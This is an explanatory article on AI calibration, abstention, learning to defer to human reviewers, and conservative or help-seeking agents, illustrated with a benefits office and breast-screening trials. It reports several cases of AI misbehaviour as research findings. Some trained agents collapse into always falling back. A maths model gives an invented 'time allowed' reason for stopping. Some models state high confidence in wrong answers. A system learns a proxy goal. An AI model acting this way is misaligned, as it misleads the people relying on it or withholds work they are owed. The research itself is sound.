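| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on right answers was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which suggests that it stated nearly 100% confidence in almost everything. No confidence threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones using such scores. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from the researchers' own university, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for new tasks, but calibration improved on the trained task, where it had been very bad to begin with.

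The calibration reward clearly improved calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty first only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. But the model trained with the reward was still weak at ranking its answers. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time on the trained task and 68% on new tasks, where chance would give 50%. Any confidence threshold that lets through a useful number of right answers will therefore also let through many wrong ones. On new tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

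### Rewarding the decision to stop

An agent may overwrite a record long before it gives a final answer and can state its confidence in it. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train the agent to use a fallback, such as replying "I don't know", undoing its changes or handing the task to another system. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value between 0 and 1, for the fallback. If its probability of success is p, trying gives an average reward of p, so it should try only when p is greater than c.

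Ordinary training methods often fail to find this solution. Policy-gradient methods compare runs of the same task and make those with higher rewards more likely. Suppose that early in training an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and c is 0.4. Falling back gives twice the average reward of trying, so the agent falls back more and more, even if practice would have raised its success rate to 80%. Once it falls back on 99.9% of runs, it has hardly any attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero as any one outcome becomes dominant, so an agent that always falls back can get stuck doing so.

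Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

Falling back avoids errors and so improves the second term, but only success improves the first. The objective counts only success at c = 0 and only the avoidance of errors at c = 1. The logarithms keep the training signal from vanishing when success is rare. For example, with c = 0.4, an agent that never errs might raise its success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% while its fallback rate drops by the same amount. Its average reward under the original scheme would rise by only 0.0006, while the logarithmic objective would rise by 0.42.

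The software samples a batch of attempts at each task and gives more weight to those with rarer outcomes. If a batch of 32 contains one success, 27 fallbacks and four errors, the success gets 43 times the weight of each fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the original rewards. The method can add a smoothing constant that reduces this ratio. If the batch contains no successes, the method has none to give extra weight to, so very hard tasks can still be a problem.

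The logarithms also change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a task has a fixed 10% chance of success and c is 0.8. Under the original rewards, the agent should always fall back. The logarithmic objective is highest when the agent tries on about 22% of runs, which produces errors on about 20% of all runs. A benefits office would presumably want to treat the same claim the same way each time, which this objective does not guarantee.

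### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

The first experiment trained a small neural network to navigate a maze. Reaching the goal within 50 steps counted as success, taking a clear passage to a safe square counted as the fallback, and hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With c = 0.4, agents trained with two common policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, soon went to the safe square every time. In further tests with RLOO, the useful range of c was narrow. The agent stopped using the fallback at 0.1, made some progress and then stalled at 0.2, and always fell back at 0.3 or above. GracefulRL reached more goals with fewer errors than the alternatives, including one that kept adjusting the fallback reward to the agent's current success rate. At c = 0.8, however, GracefulRL agents trained on batches of 16 or 32 attempts still ended up always falling back, and only batches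 of 64 preserved some success.

For mathematics, Arora and colleagues trained the Qwen3 language models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each model learned five levels of caution at once. Each problem ended with an instruction on how careful to be, from "always attempt an answer" at c = 0 to "avoid guessing" at c = 0.8, and training used the matching value of c. The fallback was to reply "I don't know".

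The most striking result came from the larger model on problems from AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition. Its errors fell from 79.1% of problems with the boldest instruction to 8.9% with the most cautious, while its successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since successes, fallbacks and errors add up to 100%, the success rate was at most 20.9% with the boldest instruction and 17.8% with the most cautious. With the most cautious instruction, the model therefore answered at most 26.7% of the problems and got at most two-thirds of those right.

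That is a big improvement on a model that was wrong about four times in five. Per 100 problems, the cautious setting produced 3.1 fewer right answers and 73.3 more replies of "I don't know", so it is better if such a reply is worth more than about 4% of a right answer. But a model that tried only problems it was at least 80% likely to solve should be right on at least 80% of its answers. Under the rewards used in training, the cautious model scored at most 76.4 points per 100 problems, while a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored 80. The cautious model may answer too often partly because of the logarithmic objective, which at this setting allows an error rate of up to 20% on a hard problem.

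GracefulRL also beat the calibration reward combined with a threshold, with more successes and lower error rates for both model sizes. The smaller model was a limited test of the calibration reward, because it only ever stated confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. With the larger model, accuracy on AIME peaked about 400 steps into training and then declined, while the Brier score kept improving. Damani and colleagues proved that the highest reward goes to the answer most likely to be right, but this does not guarantee that training will produce a model that gives that answer.

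The cautious models often gave a reason for stopping, such as a missing technique or a result that failed a check. These explanations could help a reviewer, but some are odd. In one example, the model stopped because it was not confident of solving a coin-counting problem "within the time allowed", although the problem set no time limit. Some evidence suggests that the caution carries over to other subjects, as more cautious instructions also led to better abstention on AbstentionBench, a question set that includes many with no proper answer.

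The Minesweeper experiment is closer to the work of an agent, because a bad move cannot be undone. The model played on a board of 36 squares with six hidden mines. Uncovering every safe square was a success, hitting a mine or making an invalid move was an error, and running out of turns unharmed was the fallback. Arora and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 500 new boards:

| Method | c | Success | Fallback | Error |
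|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At c = 0.5, GracefulRL increased successes and cut errors by almost two-thirds. The model trained only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when it had little chance of finishing safely and nothing to lose by taking risks. Arora and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward leads the model to safer positions, from which it can win more easily. Deduction alone was enough to solve all of these boards, so caution may help less where the outcome depends partly on chance, as with a casual worker's future earnings.

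### When there is no answer key

The models that learned to state their confidence or stop had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. In the tests on Gemini, GPT-5 and the others, the researchers changed only the instructions they gave the models and how they used the answers. Larger models might learn caution more easily, or their mistakes might be harder to anticipate. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or very long tasks, and they acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify and may differ a lot between fields.

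The more serious problem for a benefits office is that it lacks reliable answers to base the rewards on. In all the training experiments, software could check each result against a known answer or the rules of a game. The office has past decisions, some of which were wrong. Suppose it wrongly refused 1,000 claims and only 100 of those claimants appealed successfully. If the office treats every decision that stood as correct, training will reward the model for repeating the other 900 mistakes. With the calibration reward, the model will also learn to state high confidence in those mistakes, especially if the people who rarely appeal share a trait that appears in their files.

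The fallback also needs a value. If c were the same for all claims, a delay would count the same for someone with savings as for someone facing eviction, as it would with a single d in Chow's rule. The office could vary c from claim to claim, but none of these experiments tested a model that had to weigh the harm to a particular person.

It could build a better answer key by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of old claims again, including claims that nobody appealed, without seeing the original decisions. Matching the 20,000 questions that Damani and colleagues used would take about 6,700 hours at twenty minutes a claim, and the answer key would still contain the caseworkers' own mistakes.

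## The view that systems and people should divide the cases between them

Chow's rule sets a confidence threshold using the same penalty, d, for every referral, so the office refers a claim whenever the system is unsure, even if the caseworker is likely to get it wrong. Researchers who work on "learning to defer" think that low confidence alone is the wrong test. They would send each claim to whoever is more likely to decide it correctly, which requires estimating the caseworker's chance of being right as well as the system's.

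The rule is that the system should defer when the reviewer is more likely to be right about a case. If the system is 80% likely to be right about a tenant with three part-time jobs, and a caseworker who can phone the employers is 90% likely to be right, the system should defer. On a claim from a self-employed plumber, suppose the system is 70% likely to be right and the caseworker 60%. The system should then keep the claim, even though it is unsure.

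A system with a 75% confidence threshold would do the opposite in both cases. Given 1,000 claims of each kind, it would decide the first kind itself and make 200 errors, and refer the second kind to caseworkers, who would make 400, for a total of 600. Under the deferral rule, the caseworkers would make 100 errors on the first kind and the system would make 300 on the second, for a total of 400. The system alone or the caseworkers alone would make 500 errors on the same 2,000 claims, so in this example the threshold is worse than not dividing the work.

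Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that this rule gives the fewest expected errors. They also allow for a penalty for each review. If the office counts a review as 0.15 of an error, the system should hand over a claim only when the caseworker's probability of being right is more than 15 percentage points higher than its own, so it should keep both claims.

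### Learning who is better at what

Madras and colleagues, who introduced learning to defer, give the example of a system that looks for melanoma. The system is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but it should keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. For diseases the doctor knows well, it should hand the doctor more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

They also proved that the older approach, learning to abstain at a fixed penalty, is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer has the same expected loss on every case. A single threshold therefore suits an office whose caseworkers are equally reliable on every kind of claim, but that would be unusual.

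The system produces an answer and a probability of deferring to a reviewer. During training, the loss on each case is the system's own loss times the probability of keeping the case, plus the reviewer's loss times the probability of deferring. If the system's loss on a claim is 0.4 and the reviewer's is 0.1, raising the probability of deferring from 20% to 80% cuts the expected loss from 0.34 to 0.16. Training adjusts both of the system's outputs but cannot change how the reviewer decides.

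Madras and colleagues had no real reviewers for their tests, so they trained other models to simulate them and gave those models information that the system lacked. One test used American criminal records to predict which defendants would reoffend. The simulated reviewer reversed 30% of its predictions for defendants younger than average, which made it less accurate overall than the system. The best combinations were still more accurate than either the system or the reviewer alone, because the system learned to refer more of the older defendants to the reviewer and fewer of the younger ones. A system with a fixed penalty for deferring did worse at every rate of deferral.

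This supports the idea that a reviewer who is worse on average can still be worth consulting on the right cases. However, the reviewer's extra information was whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which settles the answer for those who did. No real judge could know that, so we can infer little about courts from the size of the gain.

### A loss that training can use

The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes that the system and reviewer make together. But neural networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves that number unchanged, so the number doesn't show which adjustments would help. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the number of mistakes. A badly chosen surrogate can produce the wrong behaviour even when training minimises it perfectly.

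Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The housing office's system would have three scores, for "qualifies", "does not qualify" and "defer", and softmax would turn them into shares. For each past claim, the loss is

−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the caseworker got the claim right. Suppose the shares are 60%, 10% and 30%, and the claimant does qualify. If the caseworker got it wrong, the loss is 0.51, and training raises the share of "qualifies" and lowers the other two. If the caseworker got it right, the loss is 0.51 + 1.20 = 1.71, and training raises the share of "defer".

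Over many similar claims these pulls balance. If the reviewer is right with probability r, the loss is lowest when each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + r, and the share of "defer" is r divided by 1 + r. For the tenant with three jobs, the likelier answer gets 0.8/1.9 = 42% and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9 = 47%, so the system defers. For the plumber, the shares are 0.7/1.6 = 44% and 0.6/1.6 = 38%, so the system decides. Dividing every probability by 1 + r does not change which is largest, so the system ends up following the deferral rule.

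A surrogate is "consistent" here if a system that minimised it would make the same decisions as one that minimised the expected number of mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag also prove that a version of the Madras loss for more than two answers is not consistent. When they tried it on small photographs, the system learned never to defer. The system's loss on the training images fell towards zero as it fitted them, while the reviewer's loss stayed the same, so handing over a case never appeared to reduce the loss.

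Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, and no office has either. A different guarantee, for limited models, is that if some model of the chosen type could divide the cases without error, minimising the loss should find it. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss and the losses that extend it lack this second guarantee. The Madras loss has it for many common types of model but is hard to minimise.

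### Is joint training worth the trouble?

The office could apply the rule more simply by training one model to decide claims and another to predict when caseworkers are right, then comparing the two models' confidence on each new claim. This method is also consistent, but the first model is trained without regard to what the caseworkers are good at. Suppose caseworkers never make mistakes on employees, who are most of the claimants. A simple model trained on all the claims may fit neither employees nor the self-employed well, while a jointly trained one can ignore employees and concentrate on the self-employed.

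In 200 simulated problems of roughly this kind, joint training made the combined decisions 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average. This required a setting that kept the system from learning the cases the reviewer had got right. With other settings, the two methods performed about equally.

On real data, joint training helped most when there were few training examples. With 2,000 training images and a simulated reviewer who knew half of the categories perfectly, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. With the full set of 50,000 images, the average difference was about one percentage point. On a collection of offensive tweets, the two methods were nearly level with one of the simulated reviewers, at 92.9% and 92.4%.

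Another test simulated a human reviewer using labels that ordinary people had given to photographs. This reviewer was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the system decided 52% of the images itself, and the combined accuracy was 96.3%. With separate training, it decided 79%, and the combined accuracy was 95.1%. At these rates, joint training would send caseworkers about 483,000 of a million claims, and separate training about 205,000. An office short of staff might reasonably prefer separate training, or use joint training with a penalty for each case referred to a person.

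Dividing the tweets also made errors more unequal between groups, which overall accuracy does not show. The system alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English about 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. Mozannar and Sontag paired it with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups and had a gap of only 3 points. When they divided the tweets by comparing separate confidence scores, the gap for the combined decisions rose to 45 points. Joint training did not do significantly better. The gap depends on which tweets each party decides, so checking the software and the staff separately would not have revealed the increase. Madras and colleagues add a penalty for such gaps to the training loss, which requires the office to record who belongs to which group.

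All these methods need past cases for which the office knows both the right answer and what a reviewer decided, though it does not need a reviewer's decision on every case. In the photograph test, Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for only 5,000 images, trained a model to predict where people go wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the other 50,000. But the resulting estimate reflects how well reviewers performed when the office collected the data, and it will be too high if they later tire, come to trust the machine too much or have too many files to read.

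### Several reviewers

An office with many caseworkers can choose which of them should get a claim. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) sets out the natural extension of the rule to several caseworkers. The system decides the claim itself when its best answer is at least as likely to be right as the answer of the caseworker most likely to get that claim right. Otherwise, the claim goes to that caseworker.

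Training is harder to extend to several reviewers because, if the system has a separate "defer" option for each one, all the options share the same 100%. Suppose five caseworkers are each 90% likely to be right about the tenant with three jobs. The ideal share for "qualifies" falls from 42% to 0.8/5.5 = 15%, although the best decision has not changed. A claim that all five got right also counts six times as much in training as one they all got wrong. A recent remedy rewards only one correct reviewer per case, but Montreuil and colleagues show that it lowers the scores of the other correct reviewers. The one caseworker who understands foreign pensions could therefore receive few of those cases because a generalist had a slight lead early in training.

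Their method estimates each reviewer's reliability separately, so reviewers do not compete. It beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons on pictures of clothing. This is good evidence that the older loss has a defect, though recognising clothes is a very different task from deciding claims.

Staff also come and go, and the office may find out only whether the person it chose was right. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, give a method for this situation. They prove a limit on how much worse it does per case, on average, than the best fixed rule of a simple type chosen with hindsight. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so it is about ten times smaller after a million cases than after a thousand. The method sometimes picks an option at random to learn about those it would otherwise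 neglect. The options include the system's own possible answers, so a benefits office that used the method unchanged would occasionally grant or refuse a claim at random.

A system can also choose what information the reviewer sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a system to choose both a reviewer and any extra evidence worth obtaining. A caseworker who would be the second-best choice with only the claim form may be the best choice if she also has the bank statements.

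### From old scans to a trial

Researchers have tested these ideas on more realistic cases in medicine. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presented CoDoC, a system that uses an existing diagnostic AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's opinion and the clinicians'. On mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. The study also showed that with some systems, no deferral strategy could have improved results significantly.

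Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical". The researchers used existing scans, and no patient's care depended on the result. The clinicians had also read these scans in their ordinary work, so the study could not show how they would perform if they received only the cases that were hard for the AI. A later study of liver disease, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at early scarring, the kind of complementary strengths this view relies on. Combining them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

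The strongest evidence from real use comes from a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this standard procedure or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total. When the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination.

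The AI also helped radiologists read the images. They could see the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above the software marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were instructed to read the images without the marks first and then turn them on.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening round or within two years. The table combines these results with the counts from Hernström and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

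| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The saving in work is large because most examinations had one reader instead of two. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported a 44% cut in readings in their interim results from the first 80,033 women, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, and the figure hardly changed in the full trial.

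The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). ecancer's report that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by 12% is therefore too strong. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. The result is still valuable for a programme short of radiologists, because AI nearly halved the reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

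The share of cancers found at screening was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. This improvement is harder to interpret because AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The AI group therefore had 65 more known cancers in total, although women were assigned to the groups at random. Standard screening might have found many of the extra cancers a round later, in which case earlier treatment could help. Others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

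The trial also does not show how much of the extra detection came from sorting the cases, because radiologists in the AI group had the risk scores and the marks on the images too, and the trial did not test these separately. The sorting was simpler than learning to defer, since the AI estimated the risk of cancer but did not compare its own accuracy with a radiologist's.

At least one radiologist read each examination and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the AI placed in its highest risk category. Acting alone, the software would have recalled about 400 more. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide how much human attention a case gets. It provides no direct evidence for letting AI clear low-risk scans without a human reading them, although that would save far more work.

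All the women were in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience. Results from elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection with AI rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark, and that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These were not randomised trials, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

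Mammography is also unusually well suited to this arrangement. Radiologists look for one disease in a standard set of images, a biopsy shows whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and a national system of health records helps researchers find the cancers that screening missed. Sánchez's review found that AI support improved doctors' performance in detection tasks like this one, but not in the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis it included. A housing office could copy the Swedish design by having one caseworker read every claim and a second read those with a high risk of error. The results would be much harder to measure, because nobody keeps a register of people the office wrongly refused.

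## The view that a system's actions should be limited because its self-estimates can fail

A confidence threshold and a rule for dividing cases both depend on the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right. That estimate can become less accurate on unfamiliar cases, as it did with corrupted images and later film ratings. Some theorists and safety engineers therefore want to restrict what a system may do, whatever its confidence score.

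### Answering only when every possible rule agrees

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) set a strict standard for a learner. On each case it must either give an answer within a small distance, ε, of the truth or say "I don't know", in which case it is then shown the right answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be limited, since otherwise it could pass by never answering. The cases can come in any order, even one chosen by an opponent, so the standard, unlike conformal prediction, does not need exchangeable claims.

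The simplest method lists every rule that might be true and answers only when all the rules still on the list agree. Suppose the housing office's software is set up with four possible limits on weekly income, £200, £250, £300 and £350, and people qualify if their income is no higher than the correct one.

1. The first claimant earns £180. She qualifies under all four limits, so the software grants the claim.
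2. The second earns £270. He qualifies under two of the limits but not the others, so the software says "I don't know". A caseworker grants the claim, which rules out £200 and £250.
3. The third earns £240. She qualifies under both remaining limits, so the software grants the claim.
4. The fourth earns £320. The two limits disagree, and a caseworker refuses the claim. The limit must be £300, and the software can decide every later claim.

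Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule from the list, so with four possible rules there can be at most three such answers. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict fights, knowing that one regular customer starts them and another prevents them. Ten customers can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

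Another of their examples shows the danger of guessing. An agent has to find the cheapest of three routes and learns the cost of each stretch of road by using it. After one trip along the middle route, which costs 13, an ordinary statistical fit estimates that the other two cost 14 each. The agent then always takes the middle route and never discovers that the top one costs 12. A "knows what it knows" learner works out which routes' costs follow from those it has seen. The top route's cost does not, so the learner tries that route next.

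*Reliable prediction*, a page on AI alignment, lists this kind of learning as one way to make a system predict people's answers only where its predictions are reliable, and collect more human answers elsewhere. A benefits office wants much the same thing, but it may have to refer a great many claims to achieve it. To estimate how often one kind of claimant qualifies, to within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) and with 99% certainty (δ = 0.01), the office must first refer ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) claims, or about 1,060.

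Rules that require several conditions at once, as many benefit rules do, can be far harder to learn without mistakes. Suppose a form has 40 yes-or-no questions and the software does not know which answers matter. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure will make at most 41 mistakes. A learner that is not allowed any mistakes could need to say "I don't know" around a million times, because the number can grow as 2 to the power of half the number of questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) proposes a compromise in which the learner is allowed a few mistakes so that it says "I don't know" less often. The paper's general method is slow to compute.

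The guarantee also requires the true rule to be on the list. If the income limit really depended on household size, the remaining rules could all give the same wrong answer for a large family. The simple method also needs correct answers from the caseworker. If the caseworker had wrongly refused the claimant on £270, the software would have removed the true limit from its list and then refused everyone earning between £250 and £300, without flagging any of these cases as uncertain. Li and colleagues have methods for handling random errors in the answers, but these need many more referrals.

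### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to an agent that takes many actions over time. The agent has a large set of world-models that each predict the results of any action, and it updates each model's probability as evidence comes in. It keeps just enough of the most probable models for their combined probability to exceed a chosen level, β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case performance across these models.

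Suppose a claimant has not answered two letters, and an agent at the housing office can either close her claim or keep paying while it tries to reach her. Each action has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on why she has not replied:

| World-model | Probability | Value of closing | Value of continuing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has moved away | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| She has found a job | 7% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
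| She is in hospital | 3% | 0.1 | 0.6 |

On average, closing the claim is worth 0.87 and continuing to pay is worth 0.70. With β at 95%, the agent keeps only the first two models and closes the claim. With β at 98%, it keeps all three. The worst result of closing is then 0.1, against 0.6 for continuing to pay, so the agent continues the payments.

An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world-model and a model of the mentor, each drawn at random according to its probability. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability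 that it consults the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, including ones that nobody has thought to forbid. Take any such event, E. Alongside the true model of the world there is a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence can tell the two apart while E has not happened. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin, so any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or lets the mentor choose. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

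1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true model at the start, and c is the probability of the twin divided by that of the true model.

This can require extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, the formula guarantees 99% safety only when β is at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could make all the decisions for an initial period, which would give the true model a much higher probability before the agent took over. If this raised w to 50%, β could fall to 99.9995%.

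The paper acknowledges that the agent is practical only with very simple models. The theorem also requires that the agent's set of models include the true world, and that a program of limited complexity could recognise the event to be avoided. It protects only against unprecedented events, so it offers no protection against a benefits office refusing thousands of families by mistake if the office has done so before.

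### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give guarantees for a fixed number of decisions without requiring the agent to calculate probabilities for world-models. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a large disaster. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a case and either acts alone or asks a mentor and does as the mentor would. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it in each round. Even if every round is 99.9999% safe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is only 37%.

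Most learning algorithms try every action to see what works, which is unacceptable when an untried action could be ruinous. This agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes the probability that an action will avoid catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that case. For any two cases x and x′,

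|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′,

where L is a fixed number. In other words, advice about a similar case may be slightly less safe than advice about this one, but the difference is no more than L times the distance between the cases.

Being able to ask a mentor for help does not by itself make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can face a situation where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible cases into many regions, each with its own safe action. There are so many that the agent never asks about most of them, and in those it can only guess.

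The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. A standard algorithm called Hedge proposes an action by weighting the rules according to how well they have matched the mentor so far. The agent then looks at past cases where it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar, and finds the most similar one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that case is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random from time to time so that Hedge can keep learning.

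Hedge limits the number of mistakes, while the distance check limits the harm from each one. For example, if L is 0.5 and the agent acts alone only within a distance of 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.0005 to the probability of catastrophe, and twenty mistakes add at most 0.01.

Leaving out factors that do not depend on T, the bounds are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions to the mentor: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

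where n is the number of dimensions, roughly the number of measurements that describe a case. As T grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

The share falls very slowly when cases are complicated. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 64 times as many rounds when cases have one dimension and about four trillion times as many when they have ten. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduced the second figure to about four million, which is still far too many for a benefits claim with dozens of relevant details. They suggest starting the agent with a set of past cases so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

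Their paper also extends the guarantee to an agent that must perform well as well as avoid catastrophe. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and cannot tell which is which without help or prior knowledge. With a mentor, the agent's average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well while becoming self-sufficient in such a setting, but they say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

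The 2024 paper proves a similar bound for the sum of the risks. The sum suits a benefits office better than the product does, because an eviction may do a family lasting harm but does not end the office's work, and the next family's claim still matters.

### Uncertainty about the goal

A system can also have the wrong goal, like the housing software that learned to predict which claims the staff would close instead of who qualified for help.

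In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that a system treat its written goal as evidence of what the designer wanted. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function (the formula that scores the robot's behaviour) leaves it out. A robot that takes the formula literally may drive into lava.

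Their method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the places they have in mind. The probability that Alice would write a particular function is proportional to e^(k × V), where V is how good the resulting behaviour would truly be on her test grounds and k is how skilled a designer she is. The robot then infers what she might have wanted from what she wrote. There was no lava on the test grounds, so she would have been equally likely to write this function whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, and the robot can't rule out either possibility.

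Suppose that reaching the target is worth 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps on dirt. The lava could be worth +1, 0 or −10, with equal probability. The direct path is then worth 17, 16 or 6 points, which averages 13, and the detour is always worth 12. A robot that maximised the average would cross the lava despite its uncertainty, while one that planned for the worst case would take the detour.

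Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that used the method avoided lava more often than robots that followed the reward exactly as written, even when they had only raw sensor measurements and no label for lava. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. An office could create the same problem by putting every new kind of household into an existing category before its software processes the file.

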